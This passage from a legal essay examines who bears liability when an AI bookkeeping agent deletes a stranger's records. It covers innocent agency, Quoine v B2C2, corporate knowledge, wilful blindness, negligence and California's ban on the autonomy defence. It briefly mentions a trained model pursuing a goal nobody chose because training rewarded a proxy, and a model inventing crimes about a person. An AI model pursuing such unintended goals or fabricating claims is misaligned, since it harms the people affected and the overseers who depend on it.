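The next problem is deciding which people to examine. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, divides machine learning into five layers and argues that people make deliberate choices at every layer. The table applies the layers to the bookkeeping agent.

| Layer | Who makes the choices | A choice in the bookkeeping case |
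|---|---|---|
| Objective | Investors and the developer | Whether to reward the model simply for finishing tasks |
| Training | The developer | Whether to penalise deletions without a check on ownership |
| Deployment | The provider or deployer | Which folders the agent's login can reach |
| Use | The employee | How precisely to describe the records to delete |
| Care after deployment | Users and operators | Whether anyone reviews what the agent has deleted |

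Hilbert compares a language model to a die with an astronomical number of sides, whose odds the developer shaped through training. The maker of a one-sided die knows which face will come up, but the maker of an ordinary die chooses only the odds, so their responsibility for a particular result depends on how foreseeable it was. Randomness therefore does not remove the developer's responsibility, and courts should ask what the developer knew, or should have known, about the rare and harmful results.

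This is a good way to find the people whose choices mattered, but it does less to establish what they knew. A developer that rewards a model for finishing tasks certainly intends it to finish them, but may not intend, or even suspect, that it will finish one by deleting a stranger's files. Hilbert accepts that responsibility weakens as the intention becomes less specific. The phrase "knew or should have known" also combines two standards, actual knowledge and constructive knowledge. A court that relies on constructive knowledge is already close to judging negligence.

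### Innocent agency

Criminal courts have an old method for dealing with an actor who knows nothing. In an English case of 1840, a mother named Michael, who wanted to kill her baby, gave the baby's nurse a bottle of laudanum and said it was medicine. The nurse thought the baby didn't need any and left the bottle on the mantelpiece, where her own small child found it and gave the baby a fatal dose. Michael was guilty of murder, as if she had given the poison herself.

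Lawyers call the child in such a case an innocent agent. Anyone who knowingly brings about a crime through someone too young, too disordered or too badly misinformed to be guilty counts as the principal offender. If a man persuades a deluded neighbour to burn down a house, the M'Naghten test may excuse the neighbour, but it provides no basis for convicting the man. The court can convict him under the doctrine of innocent agency.

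The rule fits AI well when a human has the guilty knowledge. Suppose the employee had a grudge against Penrow Glazing, knew whose folder it was, and told the agent that it belonged to the client. The employee would be responsible for the deletion, and no one would need to find out what the agent knew. The human doesn't have to foresee every step. Michael expected the nurse to give the poison, and she was guilty even though the nurse did not give it. Someone who orders an agent to ruin a competitor could also be guilty even though the agent chose the method.

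Hallevy bases the first of his three models on this rule. Gervais and Nay also accept it, but mention only less capable systems that do not act as agents. That limit makes sense if capable systems may know what they are doing, because courts usually don't treat an instigator as the principal offender when a responsible adult commits the act freely and with knowledge of the facts. But if machines know nothing, as Searle's argument implies, even the most capable system is an innocent agent, and there is no reason to limit the rule to less capable ones.

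Innocent agency cannot assign responsibility when no guilty human is behind the act. Mukherjee and Chang imagine a user who asks an AI system for a report on market trends. The system creates other agents, which copy large amounts of protected material. The user asked for something lawful and knew nothing about the copying. The employee who told the bookkeeping agent to delete a client's old records is in the same position.

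Prosecutors may then charge the person who was nearest. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company over its automated system. They charged the safety driver, who was supposed to be watching the road and who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The charge had some basis, because the driver had been distracted, but it did not establish what the car's designers had known.

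### Quoine v B2C2: what the programmer knew

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), a contract dispute about cryptocurrency, the Singapore Court of Appeal had to decide whose knowledge counts when software acts with no person involved at the time. Nobody faced punishment, but the judges examined the question more closely than any criminal court has yet had to.

Quoine ran an exchange on which customers traded currencies such as bitcoin and ether. To keep the market active, it also placed its own orders, using a program that took prices from other exchanges. On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to make the matching changes to this program, which stopped placing new orders. By 19 April so few of the existing orders were left that the exchange's software calculated that two customers could no longer cover their loans of ether. The software then automatically bought ether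 for them at the best price available.

The best price came from B2C2, a trading company. Its software calculated each offer from the orders already on the exchange. Because it could not run without existing orders, Maxime Boonen, the director who wrote it, had added an emergency price of 10 bitcoin for one ether. Thirteen trades went through at roughly 250 times the market price of about 0.04 bitcoin, and B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for ether worth about 12 bitcoin. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

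Quoine argued that the customers had bought by mistake and that B2C2 could not hold them to the contracts. Under Singapore law, a mistake about a term of a contract makes the contract void if the other party actually knew of it. If the other party only ought to have known, a court may still set the contract aside, but only if that party also behaved unconscionably. But nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades until the next morning.

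Four of the five judges held that the court had to look at what the programmer knew. They asked whether Boonen wrote the program knowing, actually or constructively, that only a mistaken buyer would ever accept the emergency price, and whether he meant to profit from such a mistake. The evidence showed that he had reduced the price twice, from a very high number to 50 and then to 10, and that he mainly wanted to keep the software running and protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. He knew that the orders might run out but thought a sale at that price unlikely. To have known of the mistake, the majority said, he would have had to foresee "a perfect storm of events". They also doubted that the customers' mistake counted, since it concerned how the exchange would work and not the terms of the contract. Quoine therefore had to honour the trades.

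Two academics, Low and Mik, had objected to this approach when the trial judge used it. They argued that a company that trades through software never knows about a mistake at the moment of the deal, so it would always escape, and that no programmer can know about a future mistake. The majority answered that the programmer needs to know only of the kind of mistake. They also extended the period in which knowledge counts up to the moment of the contract. If Boonen had heard about Quoine's fault on 15 April and left his program running to profit from it, that knowledge would have counted against B2C2.

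Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, would have asked what any reasonable trader would have thought on seeing the trades and the state of the market. At 6.15 the next morning, Boonen had emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". The majority thought the email came too late to show what he knew at the relevant time, but Mance thought it proved that anyone who looked would have seen the mistake at once. He wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords", and that people who use them do not agree to be bound by an obvious malfunction.

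Mance's test is attractive when a court can simply reverse a windfall, and he stressed that reversal would have harmed no one else. It is less suitable for assigning blame because it gives the imaginary trader information that no real person had. Any bookkeeper who had watched the agent open Penrow Glazing's folder and checked the registration number would have stopped the deletion. That may be a reason to compensate Penrow Glazing, but it doesn't show that anyone behaved badly.

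### Fixed programs and trained models

The majority emphasised that B2C2's program was deterministic, meaning it always produced the same output from the same input. But their method also depends on a person having chosen the output. Boonen chose the number 10 and could explain to a judge why. An engineer can make a large AI model repeat its outputs exactly, but this would not help a court, because no human chose those outputs. Nobody at the developer wrote a rule that led the bookkeeping agent from "the client's outdated records" to the wrong folder.

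Hilbert similarly contrasts a programmer, who knows what a fixed algorithm will produce, with an engineer who trains a model and does not know what it will write for any particular user. The trial judge in Quoine expected the law to develop, especially for a computer that could be said to "have a mind of its own".

A court could still use some of the majority's method for trained models. It could ask whether the developer knew that its model made this kind of error, and whether the developer found out before the deletion and left the model in service. The evidence would come mainly from test results and customers' complaints, with little from the code. But the majority's main question was whether only a mistaken person would ever accept the offer. A developer whose model usually deletes the right folder would pass an equally demanding test, even if the developer knew that the model occasionally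 made a disastrous error. A knowledge test for trained models therefore has to include knowledge of a risk, so it will mostly be a test for recklessness.

### What a company knows

Information about such a risk is usually scattered. A tester at the developer may know that the model confuses similar company names, a salesperson may know that bookkeepers let it delete files, and neither may know what the other knows. A court that examines them one by one will find that nobody knew strangers' records were at risk.

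An American appeal court dealt with a similar gap in 1987. The Bank of New England had failed to report large cash withdrawals by a customer who used several cheques at a time, each for less than the reporting limit. The bank argued that no single employee had known enough to realise that a report was due. Under the doctrine of collective knowledge, the court held that jurors could add the employees' knowledge together, because companies routinely divide up information.

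Mukherjee and Chang read the doctrine broadly, as a way to combine employees' purposes as well as their knowledge. Many American judges have been more cautious about purposes, with good reason. Facts known separately by three employees may together make up all the information about a danger, but their innocent purposes do not become guilty when combined. English courts have generally been stricter still. They have traditionally looked for one guilty individual senior enough to represent the company, although in 2023 Parliament widened the group to senior managers for economic crimes.

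The law professor Mihailis Diamantis thinks courts should stop looking for a company's state of mind in individual employees. *Corporate Criminal Minds* (Diamantis, 2016) proposes that jurors treat a company as they would a human defendant, and infer its state of mind from the act, the circumstances and the company's other conduct. The usual American rule attributes an employee's crime and state of mind to the employer. According to a review on the legal site Jotwell, Diamantis objects that this rule convicts some companies because of a few rogue employees and lets others escape because no single employee had the required state of mind.

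Under Diamantis's proposal, a jury might find that a developer knew its agent could delete the wrong files if the developer had blocked the agent from its own accounts, or had bought insurance against customers' claims for lost files. The jury would not need evidence of what any one employee knew.

### The corporate insanity defence

If the law can attribute a guilty mind to a company, it might also attribute a disordered one. Diamantis (2021) argues in *The Corporate Insanity Defense* that some companies should be able to plead insanity. The statutes that create the defence make it available to every qualifying defendant, and companies are legal persons. He found no company that had tried it.

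Diamantis's main example is Sun-Diamond, a company convicted after an employee illegally channelled its money to a political campaign. The employee was helping a personal friend, and the company had almost nothing to gain. The appeal court felt bound to uphold the conviction but thought Sun-Diamond looked more like a victim, and criticised the prosecutor for bringing the case. Diamantis thinks such self-defeating conduct can show that a company is broken or that someone is exploiting it, and that punishing the company then does little good. A summary of his argument on Oxford Law Blogs (2020) adds that fines work by changing how individuals behave, but individuals have little power to change a company's culture.

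According to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Mihailis Diamantis on the Corporate Insanity Defense*, a company that successfully pleaded insanity would first face limits on its business and then a treatment programme run by experts. The limits would end only when the experts and a court agreed that the company was no longer dangerous. Diamantis would not allow the defence for companies whose disorder resembles psychopathy.

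Suppose an AI developer's testers reported the confusion over names, but the report went to a mailbox that nobody read. A court that added up what the employees knew would find that the company knew of the risk. The company's lawyers could use the same facts to argue that its parts were too badly connected for it to reason about what it knew.

The M'Naghten test can separate good pleas from bad ones. Clarke's absent-mindedness was not a defect of reason. A company that passes on bad news about sales within the hour but loses bad news about safety resembles her, because it has the power to reason and isn't using it. The defence would be more plausible for a company whose managers had honestly tried to get safety reports but whose employees had blocked them.

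### Evidence of human fault in the system itself

A court that knows whose minds to examine still needs evidence about them. Mukherjee and Chang suggest looking for it in the AI system. They describe their method, operational agency, as a legal fiction that lets a court treat the system as something like an agent in order to identify the people responsible. The court would examine three features.

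- Goal-directedness is evidence of what the humans intended. If a developer rewarded a model for getting around copyright protection, that is strong evidence of intent. If it rewarded the model for keeping users engaged at all costs, and the model harmed some of them, that suggests recklessness or negligence.
- Predictive processing is evidence of what they could foresee. An agent may record a warning or a risk score before it acts, and its developer would then find it hard to call the harm unforeseeable.
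- Safety architecture is evidence of how much care they took. The court would look at the filters, the tests and the points at which a human had to approve an action.

Mukherjee and Chang then place these features in a diagram that links the developer, the deployer, the user and any other AI systems, so that a court can see how each person's choices contributed to the harm.

The proposal builds on the ordinary practice of using a company's records as evidence of what it knew. In litigation over the Ford Pinto's fuel system, for example, Ford's own cost-benefit analyses helped to show what the company knew. An AI agent's logs could serve the same purpose, and they might be more useful because the agent records them before anyone has a reason to hide anything.

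But each inference can fail. A trained model may pursue a goal that nobody chose, because training rewarded something that only resembled what the developer wanted. Its conduct then shows the developer's lack of control rather than the developer's purpose. Mukherjee and Chang suggest that a developer might be responsible for knowing about risks that appear in the training data. Since those data can include much of the public internet, this could make a developer responsible for knowing about nearly every risk anyone has ever described. They admit that courts would have to work out the limits.

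If the bookkeeping agent logged that the folder's ownership was uncertain and nobody read the log, the company had the information but no one there was aware of it. Mukherjee and Chang treat such a record as constructive knowledge, which may be enough for a negligence claim but doesn't prove the actual awareness that recklessness requires.

### The reward for not looking, and wilful blindness

The main objection to a knowledge test is that it rewards ignorance. A developer that tests whether its agent deletes things it shouldn't creates evidence against itself, while a rival that runs no tests and keeps no logs can truthfully say it didn't know. Lawyers will also worry more about what a company's engineers write down as liability depends more on actual knowledge.

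Courts already treat a person who deliberately avoids learning a fact as knowing it, under a doctrine called wilful blindness. The Singapore judges called this "Nelsonian knowledge", after Admiral Nelson, who is said to have put a telescope to his blind eye to avoid seeing an order to withdraw. Under the Model Penal Code, a set of model rules that many American states have drawn on, someone knows a fact if they are aware of a high probability that it exists, unless they actually believe that it does not.

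In *Global-Tech v SEB*, a 2011 patent case, the US Supreme Court borrowed the doctrine of willful blindness from criminal law and set out two requirements for it. The defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists, and must take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. A manufacturer had copied a rival's deep fryer, choosing one sold abroad without American patent markings. It then asked a lawyer to check for patents without telling him the design was a copy. The court found that this satisfied both requirements.

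Gervais and Nay apply the doctrine to AI. They think a court may infer that a company had the necessary state of mind if it declined to find out how an opaque system behaves under stress, although it could easily have run the tests. They offer their own experiments as proof that such tests are practical.

That answers the objection only in part. A company that failed to run a test because it never thought about the danger did not deliberately avoid the result. The requirement of a high probability is also hard to apply to a system that usually works. Suppose a developer's agents carry out a million deletions a year and delete the wrong owner's files once in every 10,000. The developer can be practically certain that about a hundred owners will lose files, yet the probability of an error in any particular deletion is only 0.01 per cent.

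Whether the developer knows of the harm therefore depends on whether a court considers a single deletion or the whole year. American tort lawyers usually require near-certainty of harm to a particular victim or a small, local group, because a firm that builds enough skyscrapers can be nearly certain that a worker will eventually be injured, yet few people would say that it injures workers knowingly.

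Recklessness is easier to apply to such cases, and Gervais and Nay prefer it. The court would ask whether the developer was aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk when it released the agent. A risk of one in 10,000 may be justifiable if the agent is very useful and the risk cannot be reduced further. The same risk is much harder to justify if comparing registration numbers would remove most of the errors at almost no cost.

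Gervais and Nay add that as evidence about AI agents accumulates, companies will find it harder to claim that they were unaware of the risks. This is reasonable for a developer, though their own experiments are modest evidence. The experiments covered only two kinds of task, and an AI coding agent designed, ran and initially evaluated them with little human direction. The argument is weaker against a small bookkeeping firm, whose staff may know only what they read in the developer's advertisements. Legislators could require companies to test their systems, but a company that broke that rule would be liable for failing to test, regardless of what it knew.

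### The people behind the deletion

In the original version of the Penrow Glazing case, a court would clear everyone. Neither company had any warning about similar names, so there is no scattered knowledge for the court to add together. The agent also can't be treated as an innocent agent, because no guilty person acted through it.

Small changes to the facts would change the result. Suppose the developer's testers had found that the agent confused similar names about once in 10,000 deletions, and the developer's sales staff had known that bookkeepers were using it on shared storage. An American court could combine what the two groups knew and hold that the developer knew of the risk. It would still have to decide whether the risk was unjustifiable, which would depend largely on how easily the developer could have added a check. An English prosecutor would probably need to find a senior manager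 who knew both facts.

Now suppose the developer had told nobody, but the bookkeeping firm received a weekly list of deletions in which the owner's name did not match the client's. After two clients complained about missing files, a partner told staff to stop opening the list because it would only cause trouble with the insurers. The partner suspected the agent was deleting other people's records and deliberately avoided finding out. If the complaints were serious enough to show that further wrong deletions were highly probable, this is wilful blindness, and a court could treat the partner as having known.

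But if the partner had been too busy to open the list and had never suspected a problem, Penrow Glazing would still have lost the same records. Under a test of knowledge, the partner's firm would not be responsible, because the partner would neither have known of a problem nor avoided learning of one.

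## The case for a duty of care in place of knowledge

The partner who was too busy to open the weekly list would probably lose a negligence case, because a reasonable bookkeeping firm would have read a list of suspicious deletions. Penrow Glazing would not have to prove what the partner or the agent knew. Several legal scholars therefore want courts to stop looking for knowledge in AI cases and to ask whether the people involved took enough care.

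### Risky agents without intentions

Much of the law bases liability on what someone intended or knew. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, point out that this could protect anyone who gives a task to an AI system from liability, because such systems have no intentions in the human sense. They propose treating AI systems as agents that create risks but have no intentions. Developers and users would then have to meet objective standards of conduct, which apply regardless of what they intended or knew.

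Judges already use such standards in two ways. Sometimes they ascribe an intention, as when they treat someone who was certain that an act would cause an injury as having intended it. At other times, as in negligence cases, they ignore intention. Ayres and Balkin would use both methods. Courts would presume that an AI program intends the foreseeable consequences of what it does. Where a claimant would normally have to prove that a human acted knowingly or recklessly, the claimant would only have to prove that the people behind the program acted unreasonably.

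They also argue that using an AI agent instead of a human one should not lower anyone's duty of care. If a human employee had carelessly deleted Penrow Glazing's folder, the bookkeeping firm would have been liable for the employee's negligence. It is hard to see why Penrow Glazing should be worse off because the firm used software.

Ayres and Balkin's main example is defamation. Someone asks a language model to list the crimes a named person has committed, and the model invents several, with dates. If the victim is a public figure, American law requires proof of "actual malice", meaning that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Ayres and Balkin think it makes no sense to ask this about a model. They compare the model to a badly designed product rather than a careless journalist, because journalists are expected to check their sources and a model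 simply generates text on request. The product comparison fits a duty of care quite well, because American design-defect law has moved towards weighing a design's risks against its usefulness, as Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work?* explains.

The designers would have to choose training data carefully, build filters, test the model, update it as new problems appeared, and warn users when it was especially unreliable. A warning would not excuse a poor design. If one company trained the model, another adapted it and a third offered it to the public, the duty of each would depend on its role. Users would have duties too. A person who writes a prompt to get damaging material about a public figure, whether or not it is true, has actual malice in the ordinary sense. Anyone else who publishes the output would have to take reasonable steps to check it, at least until models invent things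 rarely enough that relying on them is reasonable.

The law protects honest mistakes about public figures because people who could be sued for any careless error would say less, and public debate would suffer. The US Supreme Court used similar reasoning in *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), when it required prosecutors in cases about online threats to prove something about the speaker's state of mind. Ayres and Balkin argue that this reasoning does not apply to programs, which have no liberty to protect and cannot be frightened into silence.

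That is true of the program, but its developer would pay the damages and could respond by making the model refuse to discuss politicians. Readers would then lose accurate information as well as false information. Ayres and Balkin reply that courts generally apply the same standard whether they are protecting speakers or listeners, and do not excuse a malicious lie just because people want to hear it. This shows that readers have no right to malicious lies, but their interests may still matter when the error was honest. The argument for an objective standard is stronger in the Penrow Glazing case, because the only activity that liability might discourage there is deleting files without checking whose they are.

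### Mentally disordered defendants in civil courts

Civil courts already do not apply the M'Naghten test to most human defendants in negligence cases. In *Dunnage v Randall* (2015), Vince Randall visited his nephew during a severe episode of paranoid schizophrenia, fetched a can of petrol from his car and set himself alight. Randall died. His nephew, who had tried to drag him clear, suffered serious burns and escaped by jumping from the balcony. The psychiatrists agreed that Randall had been too deluded to control his actions, and the trial judge rejected the nephew's claim.

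The Court of Appeal found for the nephew. UK Human Rights Blog's *How mad must you be, not to be responsible for your actions?* (2015) quotes Lord Justice Vos as saying that no principle excuses a defendant who falls below the normal standard of care partly because of a medical problem. Lady Justice Arden described Randall's liability as something he bore in exchange for being able to move freely in society despite his illness. His household insurers were to pay, but their policy covered only accidental injury, so the illness helped the nephew by showing that Randall had not meant to hurt him.

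The general American rule is the same. Judge Kottmyer, in *Gioia v. Ratner*, a Massachusetts case of 2016, quoted it from the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a summary of the law that many American judges follow. Courts disregard an adult's mental or emotional disability when they decide whether the adult was negligent. A hospital patient, delirious after surgery, had twisted a nurse's arm behind her head, and Kottmyer refused to dismiss the nurse's claim against him. She gave three common justifications for the rule:

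- If neither party is to blame, the one whose act caused the injury should bear the loss.
- Courts avoid the difficult task of measuring a person's mental deficiency.
- Those responsible for a disordered person have a reason to prevent harm to others.

The rule has limits. Courts expect less of children, and they excuse an adult whose illness takes away control altogether and without warning. In *Mansfield v Weetabix*, a lorry driver who did not know he had a medical condition crashed into a shop when his blood sugar fell, and his employer was not liable. Some American courts make an exception when the injured person is a paid carer. Justice Sullivan (2000), in *Carol Creasy v. Lloyd Rusk*, held that a man with Alzheimer's disease owed no duty to the nursing assistant he kicked while she was putting him to bed. And if a claim depends on intention, a mentally disordered defendant is liable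 only if they actually had it.

Critics think the rule is unjust. Pullar (2019) argues that Randall was no more able to behave reasonably than the lorry driver, and that the courts should not treat them differently because one man's illness was mental and the other's physical. Pullar wants Parliament to let judges excuse some mentally ill defendants. In *Mental Disabilities and Duty in Negligence Law*, Eggen (2024) argues that the American justifications for the rule are out of date, partly because brain imaging has made diagnosis more accurate.

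These criticisms have much less force against a duty of care for companies that use AI. It may be unfair to demand care from someone too ill to take it, but the partner in the bookkeeping firm was able to read a list. Proof is also harder with an AI agent than with a human patient, and a developer can change its model far more than a family can change a sick relative. The argument about who should bear the loss is harder to apply to AI. Randall's estate was liable because Randall had acted, but an AI agent has no estate, so Penrow Glazing would have to show that a person or company was at fault, or was answerable for the agent as an employer is for an employee.

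### Negligence step by step

Suppose Penrow Glazing sues the bookkeeping firm for its own carelessness. It must prove four things, each on the balance of probabilities.

To be liable for negligence, the firm must have owed Penrow Glazing a duty of care. The two companies had no contract, but negligence law does not require one, because it exists largely to protect strangers. California's civil code, for example, makes everyone responsible for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care in managing their property. The duty is easier to establish against the firm, which gave the agent access to the storage, than against a developer that did not know who was using the agent.

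A firm breaches its duty of care if it takes less care than a reasonable firm in its position would. Judges expect professionals to show the ordinary skill of their profession, and they make no allowance for inexperience. In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), the English Court of Appeal held a learner driver to the standard of a competent one. A firm in its first week of using AI agents therefore could not excuse itself by saying it was still learning how they worked.

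On causation, Penrow Glazing must show that it would have kept its records if the firm had taken proper care, and that the loss was of a foreseeable kind. How much the agent's opacity matters depends on which precaution was missing. If it was separate software to compare the registration numbers and block the command, that software would have stopped the deletion whatever was going on inside the agent. If the complaint is instead that the firm gave the agent vague instructions, Penrow Glazing must prove that clearer ones would have changed what the agent did. That is much harder, although rerunning the agent with better instructions could provide some evidence.

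The damage must be of a kind that courts compensate. Courts readily compensate injury and property damage, but they are cautious about purely financial losses. Penrow Glazing would want to argue that destroying its files was property damage, and the firm's lawyers would probably dispute this.

Of the four, breach comes closest to replacing the test of knowledge, because a court has to decide how much care was enough.

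### Putting a price on care

In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand had to decide whether a company had been careless in leaving its barge unattended in New York harbour, where it broke loose and sank. He suggested comparing three quantities. B is the burden of taking the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. Leaving out the precaution is negligent if

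B < P × L.

Suppose a check on registration numbers would cost the bookkeeping firm $40,000 a year. Without the check, the agent has a 2 per cent chance each year of destroying a stranger's records and causing a loss of $5 million. The expected loss is 0.02 × $5,000,000, or $100,000 a year. If the check would remove the whole risk, the firm is negligent in not using it.

However, the firm may not know the probability. If nobody can say how the agent decides who owns a folder, the chance of a disaster might be from 0.2 to 2 per cent, and the expected loss between $10,000 and $100,000. The check is worth buying only if the probability is above 0.8 per cent, which is well inside that range of probabilities.

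An average does not settle the matter, because it depends on how one represents ignorance. If every value from 0.2 to 2 per cent is equally likely, the average is 1.1 per cent and the expected loss is $55,000, so the firm should buy the check. But someone who does not know the order of magnitude might think a value between 0.2 and 0.63 per cent as likely as one between 0.63 and 2 per cent, since each range covers roughly a threefold increase. Treating equal ratios as equally likely across the whole range gives an average of about 0.78 per cent and an expected loss of about $39,000, slightly less than the check costs.

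A court could still ask why the firm did not find out more. If every value is equally likely, there is a one in three chance that the true probability is below 0.8 per cent and the check is a waste of money. Skipping the check in those cases would save an average of $15,000, so a trial run that revealed the true probability would be worth up to $5,000. If the firm could have run the agent on copies of old folders for $2,000, that trial run was itself a reasonable precaution, and the firm was careless to omit it. A duty of care therefore has a major advantage over a test of knowledge, under which a company can benefit from not looking.

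The formula can also help show who should take the precaution. A check that costs one small firm $40,000 might cost the developer little more to build once for all its customers. The developer's failure to build it would then be harder to excuse than the firm's failure to buy it.

Few judges do this arithmetic, and some losses, such as a death, are hard to express in dollars. Still, the example shows that opacity remains a problem when a court stops asking what the agent knew, because the court needs to know how often the agent goes wrong, though people can measure this from outside.

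### Bathaee's sliding scale

Bathaee (2018), a lawyer with a computer science degree, argues in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* that opacity undermines legal tests of intention in several ways. A bank might tell a trading program only to maximise profit, and the program might do so by manipulating the market. Prosecutors would have to prove that someone meant to influence prices, and the bank could truthfully deny it. Other tests examine the reasons for a decision, which nobody can extract from an opaque system. Still others must be met before a case can proceed. Someone who challenges a law as discriminatory under the US Constitution may have to prove discriminatory intent, which could be impossible if the government relied on an AI system.

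Causation has a similar weakness, according to Bathaee. Courts limit liability for negligence to foreseeable harm, and a developer that cannot predict what its system will do may be unable to foresee the harm. A claimant may also be unable to prove that the system used the wrong information.

How serious this problem is depends on how opaque the system is. Bathaee distinguishes strong black boxes, whose decisions investigators can learn nothing about even afterwards, from weak ones, which experimenters can probe to roughly rank the factors that mattered. He admits that both are idealisations. An agent that investigators can rerun on altered folders is closer to the weak kind, so his most pessimistic conclusions do not apply to it.

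He opposes a general rule that AI systems must be transparent, because it might effectively ban the most capable ones and would burden small companies most. He also rejects strict liability as a general solution. He would vary the legal test based on how closely humans supervise a system and how well they can understand it.

| | Transparent system | Opaque system |
|---|---|---|
| More supervision | The usual tests of intent and causation | Reliance on a system that the user does not understand is evidence about the user's intent and about whether the harm was foreseeable |
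| Less supervision | Relaxed tests, based on whether the developer or user was careful in choosing, limiting and monitoring the system | Broad liability, with the developer or user bearing the risks of opacity |

If a bank uses an opaque model to value houses and ignores valuations that are obviously wrong, it might be reckless or wilfully blind. For systems that act alone, Bathaee borrows from the law on employers who hire, train or supervise their staff carelessly. If the system is also opaque, he would ask whether it was reasonable to let it act alone. The court would consider what might follow from using a system that nobody understood, so the defendant could not avoid liability by arguing that this particular error was unpredictable. In the most dangerous settings, such as medical procedures, he would hold the developer or user liable for harm the system caused, however careful they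 had been.

The bookkeeping agent falls in the bottom right corner of the table, since nobody approved the deletion and nobody can read the agent's reasons. But today's AI agents are all largely opaque, so almost any agent that works unsupervised would fall there too. If a court treats the use of an opaque agent as careless in itself, it imposes something very close to strict liability, which Bathaee says he wants only in some settings.

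A more moderate version of his idea would work better. When opacity makes a risk uncertain, the court could resolve the uncertainty against whoever chose to use the system. The bookkeeping firm would have to plan for a 2 per cent chance of disaster unless test results supported a lower figure. It could still use the agent, but it could not treat its lack of information as evidence of safety.

### California's ban on the autonomy defence

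Under section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the claimant may not argue as a defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. Assembly Bill 316 added the section, which took effect on 1 January 2026. In *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), the office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell presented the law as a simple guardrail, and Krell referred to cases in which AI had coaxed children into self-harm or suicide.

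The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted", which seems right. The section creates no new duty of care and does not make anyone automatically liable, so Penrow Glazing would still have to prove every element of its claim. Defendants keep every other defence, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The bookkeeping firm could not argue that the agent acted on its own, but it could argue that no reasonable firm would have expected the agent to confuse the two companies, or that the developer should have built in a check.

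The distinction between these arguments may be hard to maintain. A lawyer who can't argue that the agent acted autonomously can still call an engineer to testify that nobody could have predicted what it would do, and the jury will hear much the same facts. But autonomy no longer defeats the claim by itself, so the firm has to connect the agent's behaviour to a recognised issue such as foreseeability. The statute leaves the courts to decide whether AI harms are foreseeable.

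Under the section, a claimant must still prove that the defendant acted knowingly if the Californian claim requires it. The law stops a company from using its AI system as an excuse, but it does not adopt Ayres and Balkin's proposal to replace knowledge with reasonableness.

### Objections to a duty of care

Some people will feel that negligence is too mild a word for serious wrongdoing. If a court could find only carelessness, a partner who watched strangers' records disappear and did nothing would receive the same verdict as one who was merely busy. Negligence need not even involve moral fault. In the learner driver's case, Lord Denning said that she was not morally to blame but was legally liable because she was insured and the risk should fall on her.

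Supporters of a duty of care can reply that it need not replace every inquiry into what people knew. Courts could stop asking what the agent knew and still punish a partner who deliberately ignored the evidence. Many American courts can also add punitive damages when a defendant's conduct was much worse than careless. Ayres and Balkin themselves would consider a person's intentions when that person deliberately prompts a model for lies. This reply is convincing, but it means a duty of care solves only part of the problem, because a verdict meant to reflect how bad the conduct was still requires evidence of what a human knew.

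A duty of care is also less useful in criminal courts. English law has no general offence of negligently destroying someone's property. Its best-known crime of negligence, gross negligence manslaughter, requires a death, an obvious and serious risk of death beforehand, and conduct bad enough for a jury to call it criminal. The Model Penal Code likewise requires a gross departure from reasonable care, and few of its offences can be committed by negligence.

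Even where criminal negligence is available, it may be hard to apply to AI. *Negligence Failures and Negligence Fixes* (Giannini and Kwik, 2023) examines automated cars. A driver who switches on the automatic system may know that such cars sometimes crash, but have no idea that this one is about to hit a pedestrian. Courts must decide whether awareness of the general risk is enough. The driver also has limited control over what the car does, and because so many people helped build it, there may be no single engineer who was careless enough to convict.

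Giannini and Kwik call requiring a human to watch the system at all times a crude fix. It often removes the benefit of automation, and people are poor at watching a machine that almost always works. The watcher can also become a scapegoat, as some think happened to the safety driver in the Uber case. The limits of human attention are also a problem for Bathaee's scale. An employee who approves a thousand deletions a day supervises the agent only nominally, so a court should not treat the system as closely supervised.

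Giannini and Kwik prefer specific rules that assign responsibility in advance. They compare legal models from Singapore, France and the United Kingdom, which include immunity for some users and offences for producers who mislead people about what a system can do. Legislators could similarly make it an offence to release an agent that can delete files if the developer has not tested it on records with similar names. A prosecutor would then have to prove only that the developer had skipped the test, which is much easier than proving what anybody foresaw. But this approach works only for dangers that legislators have already noticed.

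The hardest objection to answer is that nobody has settled what reasonable care in training a model involves. A court judging a surgeon can hear from any of thousands of other surgeons about what they would have done, but only a few companies train the most capable models. Those companies change their methods from one model to the next and keep much of what they do secret. Developers would learn what the law required only when they lost a case, because a jury might conclude after a disaster that the developer should have run whichever test would have revealed the fault, even though it could have run countless others.

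Courts have set standards for new technology before. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm that their crews would have avoided if they had heard the weather forecasts by radio. Most tug owners did not supply radios at the time, but Judge Hand held the owners liable because a whole industry may be slow to adopt a sensible precaution, and courts must be able to say so. The radio was cheap, already on sale and obviously useful, as a comparison of registration numbers would be in the bookkeeping case.

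Courts can begin with precautions around the model, such as limits on what an agent may delete, backups, and human approval for commands that cannot be undone. Judges and jurors can assess these without understanding how training works. For training itself, legislators or regulators could set minimum standards. Ayres and Balkin suggest a similar approach to copyright, in which a company could rely on the fair use defence if it had taken a listed set of reasonable steps, such as filtering out copied passages. Such a list would give developers some certainty, but they could also use it as an excuse to do nothing more.

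Better standards would not help Penrow Glazing if everyone had met them. Suppose the firm had bought the check and read its weekly lists, the developer had tested the agent thoroughly, and the agent had still deleted the folder because of an error that no reasonable precaution would have caught. Neither company would have been negligent, so Penrow Glazing would have to pay for its own lost records.

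## The case for liability without proof of fault

Under strict liability, Penrow Glazing could recover its losses even if both companies had been careful. It would have to prove that the agent destroyed its records and, under some rules, that the agent was defective, but not that anyone knew of the risk or should have done more about it.

### Why a careful company should pay

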